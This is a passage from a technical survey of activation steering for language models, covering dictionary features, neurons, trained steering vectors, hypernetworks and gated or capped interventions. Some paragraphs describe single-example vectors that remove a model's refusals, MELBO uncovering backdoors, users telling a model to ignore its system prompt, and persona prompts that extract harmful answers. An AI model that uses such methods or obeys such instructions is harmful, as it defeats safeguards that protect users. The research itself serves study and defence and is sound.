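Political features also had effects outside their own topic. Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion raised the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for a feature about immigration, even though the abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration. Part of this may reflect opinions that tend to occur together in the training data, since prompts had about as much effect on unrelated topics as features did in Anthropic's preliminary comparison. The implementation steered the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may also have contributed.

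A more recent study, *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), found much heavier losses. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a request in plain language, such as "be funny". The tool generates texts with and without the behaviour, finds the dictionary features that distinguish them, optimises a value for each and returns a short list of features and values. The study tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, asking two Llama models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

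| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

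Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but compared with no steering, it lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points in the smaller model and 12.1 in the larger one. The judge's ratings of behaviour clustered at 1 and 5, so an average of 3.3 mostly means that steering worked completely on some questions and failed completely on others. Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that never gave an answer in the required format. The researchers counted these as wrong, and they were often incoherent.

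Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Their prompt kept accuracy intact but changed very little, raising the average behaviour score by only 0.02 on the 70B model. A few behaviours had hardly any room for improvement because answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical. The results therefore show that this prompt was safe, but they are weaker evidence of how much a carefully written one could achieve.

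The online shop first wanted a professional tone, which already scored 4.9 without steering. It later wanted warmth, which is closer to the request to be emotional and empathetic. That behaviour scored near 1 without steering, and steering for it left Llama 8B with 33.3 per cent of answers correct. However, Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, whereas Anthropic had tried nine strengths and found the damage concentrated at the extremes. Lower strengths might have preserved more accuracy while changing the behaviour less.

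*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before steering, whether a feature will push in a consistent direction across contexts and how much it will disturb other features. The predictions use easily computed statistics, such as how often the feature is active together with others and which words it promotes directly. Selecting features by these predictions made steering cleaner in new contexts, but whether the gain came in consistency or in less disturbance depended on the model.

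### What the operator saves

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation, and the result works for only one model, usually at one layer, so an operator will normally depend on a dictionary of features that somebody else has published. That dictionary has to contain a usable feature for the concept the operator wants, and the operator has to be able to find it by searching the labels. If the dictionary splits formality across several features, or has one only for legal language, an operator who wants a formal tone may steer the model towards something unintended.

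In return, the operator needs no labelled examples. This advantage was greater before language models could easily write such examples. Auto Steer itself generates contrasting texts to find its features. For a trait that an operator can describe in a sentence, a difference in means therefore takes little more effort than searching a dictionary, and it does not depend on the dictionary containing that trait. Researchers dispute how well the two approaches steer. *Steering LLMs?* challenges the low ranking of sparse autoencoders on the benchmark AxBench.

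### Steering with single neurons

Language models already contain a large set of directions that nobody has to train. The MLP in each layer consists of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

Neuron $i$ computes a number $a_i$ from the current activation and adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself switches on in certain contexts. An engineer can steer with a neuron by adding $w_i$ at a chosen strength, whether or not the neuron would have fired.

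Researchers had largely given up on reading single neurons, since the same neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead look at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron fires, did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Two weeks earlier, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire had reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finding that neurons can be described concisely and their firing can be predicted.

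Shone and Dunlap choose neurons for a behaviour using three kinds of evidence: the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly, an automated description, and a readout of its output vector through a tool called the J-lens. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picks the neurons that match. Including the output vector addresses the main weakness of labels based on input alone. Engineers still need to check the sign, because $a_i$ can be negative. The "John" neuron makes the name more likely by adding $-w_i$, so adding $w_i$ would presumably make it less likely.

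Shone and Dunlap compared the chosen neurons with trained tools, in which they include sparse autoencoders, probes and ordinary steering vectors. On open-weight models, the neurons steered behaviour about as well as the trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator with access to the weights may therefore find labelled data worth collecting for a monitor, even where a neuron is good enough for steering.

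## Training the intervention by gradient descent

Engineers can train a steering vector by gradient descent. They run the model with the vector added, measure how probable the desired answers are, and adjust the vector to make them more probable, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Engineers can instead compute a difference in means, or pick a dictionary feature or neuron, without looking at what the model writes once they add the vector. They may test several of these vectors and keep the best, but testing does not improve any of them.

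### Supervised steering vectors

The simplest edit to train is the familiar $h_\ell + \alpha v$. The online shop collects customer questions $x$ with formal replies $y$, starts from an arbitrary $v$ and minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v)$$

This is the objective of supervised fine-tuning with the sign reversed, but training changes only the numbers in $v$. At each step, an algorithm works backwards from the output through the later layers to calculate how a small change in the activation would affect the loss, then adjusts $v$ to reduce the loss.

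In the toy model, the difference in means made replies less formal, because formality depended on the activation's third number minus its first. The gradient of that quantity is (−1, 0, 1), so training pushes $v$ in that direction from any starting point. However, the loss doesn't require a vector that steers towards formality to detect it as well. Used as a detector, this direction ranks the casual replies as more formal, because its dot product is −1 with both casual replies and −2 with both formal ones.

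As in fine-tuning, the vector may also learn anything else the example replies share, such as refusing refunds. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew the strength $\alpha$ at random from a set of values during training, so that the vector had to work at all of them. They found that this made training considerably more stable.

The loss can use a reward instead of example answers. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B and trained about 100,000 bias parameters, which add a fixed vector in each layer. The model answered each maths problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. Accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 reached 76.67 per cent, slightly above the paper's own version trained with the correct answers. Training used the test problems themselves, without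 labels, but the vectors also transferred to 4,500 other problems.

### Edits that depend on the activation

LoReFT, short for low-rank representation fine-tuning, replaces the fixed vector with a small learned function of the activation:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

For an activation of $d$ numbers, $R$ and $W$ are matrices with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. Training fits all three to the example answers with the same loss as before. The rows of $R$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $Rh$ gives $r$ coordinates of the activation. $Wh + b$ gives their target values, and $R^\top$ turns the difference between the target and current values back into a vector of $d$ numbers. Multiplying the formula by $R$ gives $Rh' = Wh + b$, because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix. The edit therefore sets these coordinates exactly to their target values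 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Two simpler edits are special cases. If $W = R$, the formula reduces to $h + R^\top b$, which adds a fixed steering vector. If $W = 0$, every activation gets the same values in the chosen coordinates, much like clamping. Other choices of $W$ allow edits that neither special case can make. Suppose that in the toy model $R$ = (0, 0, 1), $W$ = (1, 0, 0) and $b$ = 1. The edit then sets the third number to the first plus one, so (1, 2, 0) becomes (1, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 2) becomes (4, 1, 5). The third number minus the first is now 1 for every reply, so all replies are equally formal, whereas a fixed vector would have preserved their differences in formality.

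LoReFT edits the model's hidden representations only at the prompt tokens, and these edits affect the answer through attention. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains simple vectors that are also applied only to the prompt.

ReFT-r1 goes back to a single direction $w$ but trains it to detect a concept as well as steer towards it. The detection value for token $i$ is

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

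and the edit adds $w$ multiplied by the average of the $k$ largest detection values. The loss combines the improbability of the example answers with a penalty on the size of detection values, so that $w$ does not respond to every token. Each concept needs its own training run, on texts that contain the concept and texts that do not.

### Training on preferences

Example answers tell the training procedure what to make more probable but not what to make less probable. Preference training uses pairs: for each instruction $x$, a reply $y^c$ with the desired concept and an ordinary reply $y$. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), from 2024, adapts direct preference optimisation to a steering vector. It computes

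$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_v(y^c \mid x)}{P(y^c \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_v(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

where $P_v$ is the steered model and $P$ the unsteered one, and minimises $-\log\sigma(\alpha\beta\Delta)$. The strength $\alpha$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. When $\alpha$ is negative, the ordinary reply becomes the preferred one, so the same vector learns to add the concept in one direction and remove it in the other.

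Because BiPO measures everything relative to the unsteered model, it discourages large departures from it. Wu and colleagues suspected that this makes it unsuitable for behaviour the model would rarely show by itself, such as bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log P_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log P_v(y \mid x)$$

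Dividing by the number of tokens stops long replies from counting for more. The weight $\beta^+$ is the larger of 1 and $\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y^c \mid x)$, so the training signal is stronger when the unsteered model assigns the desired reply a low probability.

Suppose both replies have 20 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the reply with the concept a log-probability of −40 and the ordinary one −20. After some training, the steered model gives them −30 and −25. BiPO's $\Delta$ is 10 − (−5) = 15, and at $\alpha = 1$ the loss has fallen to 0.20, even though the ordinary reply is still more probable under the steered model. Raising the log-probability of $y^c$ by another 1 would lower the loss by only 0.02. For RePS, $\beta^+$ is 20 and $\Delta^+$ is −30 + 1.25 = −28.75. The same improvement would lower its loss by about 1, so training continues to make $y^c$ more probable.

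RePS also trains the vector so that removing its direction from the activation makes the model prefer the ordinary reply. It projects the direction out wherever the activation has a positive component along it, and adds the loss for this to the steering loss. When Wu and colleagues trained LoRA or LoReFT with RePS, they used negative strengths instead of the projection.

They tested these methods on AxBench, a benchmark whose concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to apple trees". Each concept had 72 training pairs, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies containing the concept. For testing, they took ten new instructions per concept, using five to choose the intervention strength and the other five to measure the score. The score is again the harmonic mean of an LLM judge's ratings from 0 to 2, here for how well the reply expresses the concept, how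 well it responds to the instruction and how fluent it is. The table gives scores for Google's Gemma models, using the layer-20 concepts for the two smaller ones.

| Edit | Training | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | none | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | example answers and detection | 0.509 | 0.630 | – | – |
| Steering vector | BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 | – | – |
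| Steering vector | example answers | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | example answers | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | example answers | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS beat training on example answers in 16 of 18 comparisons, which included two layers for each of the smaller models. Its advantage for steering vectors was small on the two largest models. Scores jumped between 9B and 12B, but the larger models were tested on a different, smaller set of concepts and could write longer answers, so the jump does not show that larger models are easier to steer. A prompt still scored higher than any trained edit on the three largest models.

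Wu and colleagues also ran the vectors at negative strengths to keep a concept out of the answer. On the 12B and 27B models, RePS vectors scored 1.035 and 1.031, compared with 0.912 and 0.940 for vectors trained on example answers. A system prompt did better, at 1.297 and 1.258. In a separate test with 20 simple rules, users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In that test, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.561 on the 9B model but 0.275 on the 27B model, since models that follow instructions better also more readily follow an instruction to ignore the prompt. The RePS vector scored 0.734 on the 27B model.

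### Producing a vector from a written description

All these methods need a new training run for every concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another. It takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a steering vector for it. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model to be steered, with some of the last layers removed. In the best version, it also takes the steered model's activations on the user's prompt through additional attention modules, so the same description gives a different vector for each prompt. The loss is again the improbability of example answers, but the gradient now changes the hypernetwork.

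Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on about 16,000 AxBench descriptions, with 72 prompts for each. On 500 descriptions not seen in training, it scored 0.608 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.934 with Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630 with the same models, even though its vectors were trained specifically for the concepts it was tested on. HyperSteer's performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions, so each further gain of the same size needs several times more data.

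HyperSteer scored 0.742 and 1.091 on descriptions from the training set, compared with 0.606 and 0.892 for the RePS vectors. A version that read only the description, and so produced one fixed vector per concept, scored lower than both, at 0.512 and 0.751. Most of HyperSteer's advantage therefore comes from adapting the vector to the prompt, and an operator who has examples of one concept can get a better fixed vector by training it directly.

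HyperSteer makes most sense for someone who needs many vectors. Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. To reach the same loss, HyperSteer needs fewer operations per concept as the number of concepts grows. According to Sun and colleagues' fitted curve, it drops below ReFT-r1 at about 280 concepts and levels off near 88 trillion operations per concept. The shop needs only one formal and one warm style, so training its own hypernetwork would take more computation than it saved. If somebody else has trained one for its model, the shop still has to run a network about as large as the model. The largest version for Gemma-2-2B has 0.998 times as many parameters as Gemma.

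### Whether the form of the edit or its training matters more

Comparisons between methods often change both the form of the edit, such as a fixed vector or a low-rank function, and the estimator, the procedure that sets its numbers. *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026), a companion to Hewitt's note on the linear representation hypothesis, separates the two. Hewitt cites it, along with the work on BiPO and RePS, as evidence that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means, while preserving text quality and interfering less with other behaviour. His own training objective penalizes moving the output probabilities away from the original model's. He also rejects the argument that averages are the more natural choice, because means of activations in high-dimensional spaces are "odd, unnatural objects" too.

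Wu and colleagues' results partly support him. When each method used a single vector on the 9B model, the difference in means scored 0.322 and RePS scored 0.892. But BiPO, which also uses gradient descent, scored only 0.217. In Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, the weights of a trained probe also steered worse than the difference in means. Gradient descent helps only if its objective rewards the behaviour that the engineer wants in the output.

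Once the objective is suitable, the form of the intervention can matter more than the choice of objective. On the 27B model, training the fixed vector with RePS instead of on example answers raised its score by 0.04, while the scores of the three forms trained with RePS ranged from 0.436 for LoReFT to 1.269 for the vector. More flexible edits did better on the 2B model and worse on the larger ones. Wu and colleagues think a longer search for good settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT, so the ranking may change.

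The scores may also exaggerate the gap between averaging and training. The figures for the difference in means came from the original AxBench runs, whereas Wu and colleagues tried at least 72 combinations of settings for each trained method. The judge may also be biased. In the HyperSteer experiments, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training answers and graded the results, and training on answers from Gemma gave lower scores. Sun and colleagues suggest that Gemma's answers may have been worse, or that the judge may favour text like its own. If the judge does favour such text, any edit trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers would have an advantage over one computed from averages.

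Shone and Dunlap's comparison does not show that untrained neurons match vectors optimised for the output, so the apparent conflict with Hewitt may not be real. AxBench also has a limitation for an operator like the shop, because most of its concepts are topics to mention rather than styles to adopt.

### Training on a single example

Training a vector sometimes takes very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one example that stopped a model from refusing requests across many other inputs. MELBO, an earlier method, trains vectors without specifying a target behaviour. This let it uncover hidden backdoors and unprompted step-by-step reasoning, but its developers had to look through 32 vectors to find one that removed refusal.

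Refusal may be an unusually easy case, because a chat model already either refuses or complies with a request, and a small intervention can change which it does. Truthfulness proved harder to steer. When a group at Google DeepMind trained vectors for Gemini 1.5, including some on a single example, the vectors no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA.

One example leaves the vector badly underdetermined, because the vector has thousands of adjustable numbers. If the example is a formal reply about a refund, training may find a direction for formality, for refunds or for the particular words in that reply. Any of these would lower the loss by making the reply more probable. The shop can find out which one it has only by testing the vector on other questions.

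### Costs compared with LoRA

Training a vector does not in itself save data. Wu and colleagues gave every method the same 72 pairs per concept. A vector has fewer numbers to fit, which may help when examples are scarce. That would be consistent with the vector outperforming LoRA on models of 9B and larger, but LoRA did better on the 2B model. At equal rank, LoReFT is no smaller than LoRA. With width 4,096 and rank 4, LoReFT has 32,772 trainable numbers at one layer, and a LoRA adapter on one square weight matrix has 32,768.

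Unlike a difference in means, all the trained methods require backward passes through the model. Training a vector at layer 20 requires backpropagation only through the layers above it, while training adapters throughout the network requires it through nearly the whole stack. Each training step therefore takes somewhat less compute for the vector, but both approaches avoid updating all the weights, which would take much more.

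Either adds little memory or computation when the model is in use. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) estimates the additions for a typical model with seven billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of context. A vector adds about 0.02 per cent to the memory that the model uses to store information about earlier tokens for attention. A rank-8 LoRA adapter or LoReFT edit at one layer adds 0.39 per cent, and a 100-token system prompt adds about 2.5 per cent. The vector adds roughly 0.0002 per cent to the computation for each new token, and the adapter adds roughly 0.003 per cent. LoReFT adds nothing at that stage because it edits only the prompt.

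The adapter figure of 0.39 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions. Adapters usually cover many matrices, and two per layer across 32 layers would raise it to 25 per cent. But the estimate also assumes that each layer stores only 128 numbers per token. If each stored 8,192, the full set of adapters would again take 0.39 per cent. In either case, the savings give an operator little reason to prefer a vector to a prompt, and the vector requires extra files and engineering work. A vector's clearest advantage over LoRA is that a provider serving many customers at once can add a different vector to each request in a batch without changing the shared weights.

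### When the label stops marking a difference

As with inference-time intervention, an engineer can store a fixed steering vector as a bias term, which is one of the model's weights. The overlap with LoRA is almost as close. At rank 1, the matrices $B$ and $A$ shrink to a single column $b$ and a single row $a$, and the layer computes

$$W_0x + BAx = W_0x + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

If this layer writes to the residual stream, the adapter adds the fixed direction $b$ with strength $a \cdot x$, so it is a steering vector whose strength depends linearly on the input. If $a \cdot x$ hardly varies between inputs, the adapter acts like an ordinary steering vector.

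A much-discussed weight edit from 2026 has this structure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the maths performance of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by changing some of its MLP weights without training, and the people who published the result called it a new way of programming in weight space. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit pushes activations along a fixed direction with a strength linear in the current activation. Astra had found the direction by contrasting short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model tended to get stuck in loops. This is the usual steering method, implemented in the weights. Wang and colleagues then improved the edit by training the vector that determines its strength.

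*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering is a form of model adaptation and belongs in the same framework as fine-tuning and prompting. This is hard to dispute for trained edits, since a steering vector and an adapter can be trained on the same data with the same loss, and can pick up the same unwanted behaviors from the examples. Calling the steering vector a representation method is no reason for an operator to skip the tests for side effects that a fine-tuned model would need.

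A LoRA adapter can learn to act strongly on customer letters and weakly on product codes, and whether the edit can do this matters more to the operator than what it is called.

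## Deciding when and how strongly to intervene

A constant push $\alpha v$ also acts on text that does not need it. In the toy model, adding half of the formality vector (2, −1, 1) to every activation shifts the casual replies as intended, but it also moves the average activation of the already formal replies from (3, 1, 1) to (4, 0.5, 1.5). In the online shop's answers, the same push changes the activations for order numbers and refund dates. A smaller $\alpha$ disturbs these less but also shifts the casual replies less, and a larger one can make the text incoherent.

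A gate avoids this compromise by setting the strength of the intervention from the current activation. It can switch the intervention on for certain inputs, keep the activation above a minimum, or compute a separate strength for every token. Any gate can also act where it should not or fail to act where it should.

### Acting only on certain inputs

An ordinary refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a second direction, the condition vector $c$, which detects the kind of input:

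$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the projection of the activation $h$ onto $c$, and $f(s)$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. In some layers, $f(s)$ is instead 1 when $s$ is below $\theta$. The score $s$ is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$, although in practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function.

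To find $c$, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each prompt with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the first principal component. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison (above or below the threshold) that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with eight billion parameters, the program checks the condition at layer 7 and intervenes if $s$ is below 0.048. Once the condition holds, it adds $v$ at every later step of the answer.

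On new prompts, this raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse every subject except one, which might suit a shop that wants its assistant to discuss only orders. The restriction also held for subjects missing from the training data, such as gambling. It worked better when the permitted subject differed more in meaning from the others, so hate speech was easier to separate than legal opinions. The restriction would therefore be hard to enforce for a shop that allows questions about returns but not about consumer law.

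Conditional steering requires examples of inputs that should trigger the push and inputs that should not. Since $f$ is either 0 or 1, a harmless prompt mistaken for a harmful one gets the full push for the rest of the answer, and a harmful prompt mistaken for a harmless one gets none. An error can be worse if the condition picks the sign of the push, because it then pushes the model in the wrong direction instead of leaving it unsteered. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses this kind of condition, with a negative strength when the activation indicates a valid argument and a positive strength when it indicates an invalid one. The best variant raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

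### Keeping activations above a floor

A gate can also measure the trait itself and add only what is missing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included Anthropic researchers, used this idea to keep chat models in their usual role. Training makes a helpful assistant the default, but these models can play many characters and may drift away from that role during a conversation.

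Lu and colleagues located the default by having three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which an LLM judge found that the model had taken on the role. The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, the average activation of the model answering as itself minus the average over the fully played roles. PCA on the role vectors gave a similar main direction, with evaluators and consultants at one end, near the default assistant, and bards and ghosts at the other.

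They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model as the user. Activations stayed in the assistant's range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In a separate test, the further a model was from the assistant's end after one turn, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

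Activation capping stops the drift by setting a floor $\tau$ under the activation's component along the axis. With $u$ as the axis scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - u \cdot \min(h \cdot u - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $h \cdot u$ is above the floor $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the edit changes nothing. If it is below, the edit raises it to exactly $\tau$. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives a ceiling instead.

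The same edit can set a minimum level of formality in the toy model. The vector $v$ = (2, −1, 1) has length √6, or about 2.45, and we can set the minimum component along $v$ to half that length. The casual activation (1, 2, 0) has no component along $v$, so the edit adds half of $v$ and produces (2, 1.5, 0.5). The formal activation (3, 1, 1) has a component of 2.45, so the edit leaves it unchanged, whereas the constant push moved both activations. The formula requires $v$ to be scaled to length 1. With the unscaled $v$ and the equivalent minimum of 3 on $h \cdot v$, it would add 3$v$ to the casual activation and raise its dot product with $v$ to 18 rather than 3.

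Lu and colleagues capped two of the models, Qwen 3 32B at layers 46 to 53 of 64 and Llama 3.3 70B at layers 56 to 71 of 80. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. On 1,100 prompts designed to extract harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

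They selected the layers and floor on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Without capping, the models gave harmful answers to at least 65 per cent of the prompts, and many harmful answers remained with capping. The evidence on drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, even after the user mentioned a worried family. With capping, it answered the same user messages cautiously.

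Capping requires a reliable direction for the trait and a floor that fits normal behaviour, and normal behaviour varies between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. English was the only one in which the model's default state lay above the English floor. In the other 30, a cap set at that floor would trigger on ordinary answers, and it would push hardest in the languages with the least text on the web. Its direction would also be partly wrong, since the cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap in these languages, so its effect on the answers is unknown. A shop that calibrates a formality floor on English replies should at least check how often the cap triggers in its customers'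 other languages.

### Learning the strength from the activation

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations at each token. The model first answered under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and was then run over the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the instruction's effect on each token. This effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, a pattern that adding the same vector at every token cannot reproduce.

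Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) models learn to imitate this pattern:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Training fits the vector $v$ together with $w$ and $b$, which set the strength for each token. One objective minimizes the distance between the edited activations and the prompted ones, and the other makes the prompted answer more probable. Before training, LLM judges or scripts remove answers that do not follow the instruction and most of the incoherent ones. An extra loss term keeps the gate from closing on every token, because with a ReLU there would then be no gradient to reopen it.

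In the toy model, suppose $\alpha$ = 1, $w$ = (0, 0.5, 0) and $b$ = −0.5. The strength is then 0.5 for the average casual activation (1, 2, 0) and zero for the average formal one (3, 1, 1), which gives the same result as the floor. But the casual average comes from two replies with activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and their strengths are 0 and 1. So a learned gate can use a feature that separates the groups on average and still miss individual replies.

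Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three undesirable traits, including flattery, at the same level of coherence (80 out of 100). In Llama-3.2-3B, steering one layer with a difference-in-means vector gave a trait score of 46.1. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 79.3, and adding the gate raised this to 91.1. The gate mattered less when they intervened at every layer. When coherence matched that of prompted answers, the constant version scored 95.8 and the gated one 92.5, both above the prompt's 91.5. The model's later layers apparently correct some of the misplaced steering.

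The gates failed on some formatting instructions. One direction with a variable strength can represent "use several sections" but not how many. On a test of 12 kinds of format in Gemma-2-9B, the best gated version followed 71.9 per cent of the instructions, compared with 85.7 per cent for a prompt. Adding a single-layer gate to the prompt raised its score to 93.1 per cent. Training a PSR model in this way requires a prompt that already works, so PSR is more convincing as an addition to that prompt than as a replacement for it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several activation methods, including PSR, and found that none expressed a concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects.

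Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS) keeps an existing direction and learns only the strength:

$$h' = h + (w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Without the ReLU, the strength can be negative and is linear in the activation, as in a rank-1 adapter or GPT-6 Astra's weight edit. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, most directions came from 200 labelled prompts, and ten examples of desired answers were enough to train the strengths. Training the strengths took 218 seconds on average for Llama-3.1-70B, while searching for the best constant strength took 10,604 seconds because the search has to generate and grade answers at every candidate value.

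Averaged over 11 tasks, CLAS raised accuracy from 65.1 to 86.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.4 to 88.0 per cent on the 70B model. Across the four models tested, step-by-step mathematics gained 34 points and translation gained 22. The style tasks, which are closest to what the shop wants, gained little or nothing. The score for positive sentiment rose by 1.5 points, and the score for pompous vocabulary fell by nearly 5. A well-chosen constant strength may therefore be enough for a uniform change of tone.

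Steering strength has to vary when parts of one answer need different treatment. In the same paper, models had to produce a structured file with a negative version of a text, a positive version and an exact copy. CLAS used one sentiment vector with opposite signs in the first two fields and left the copy almost untouched. No constant strength could do this, and many broke the file format. The shop could use such a gate to make the greeting in a letter warmer without altering the order number below it.

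Learned gates can severely reduce performance outside their training task. CLAS, trained to make Llama-3.1-70B refuse toxic requests, lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions by 88 points, compared with 6 points for a constant strength. The losses were far smaller, or absent, on the three other models. A likely cause is that all ten training examples called for a refusal, so the loss never rewarded keeping the gate closed on harmless questions. Conditional steering, by contrast, sets its threshold with a grid search that uses harmless prompts. Anyone training a gate would do well to include examples that need no intervention.

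A good result from a gate is also weak evidence about the direction it controls. With random directions, CLAS still reached about 72 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, while a constant strength reached about 32 per cent. The gate had evidently learned when to push in an arbitrary direction to produce the right answers.

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested CLAS separately on nine models. CLAS beat constant steering strengths on all nine, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. They added a penalty for deviating from a target strength, because the gates otherwise tended to shrink towards zero. The target was the best constant strength for each model, so an operator using this version still has to find that constant first.

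Gates trained separately also combine poorly. If the shop adds a gate for Polish to one for formality, each receives activations that the other has already changed. For pairs of a language and a behaviour, Gurgurov and colleagues measured an average score of 64.8 with separately trained gates and 82.5 with jointly trained ones. Prompting scored 72.4, and constant steering strengths scored 49.6. Joint training also partly preserved general knowledge. On two Llama models, accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 per cent with two joint gates and 41.6 per cent with two constant vectors.

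### Intervening only on the prompt

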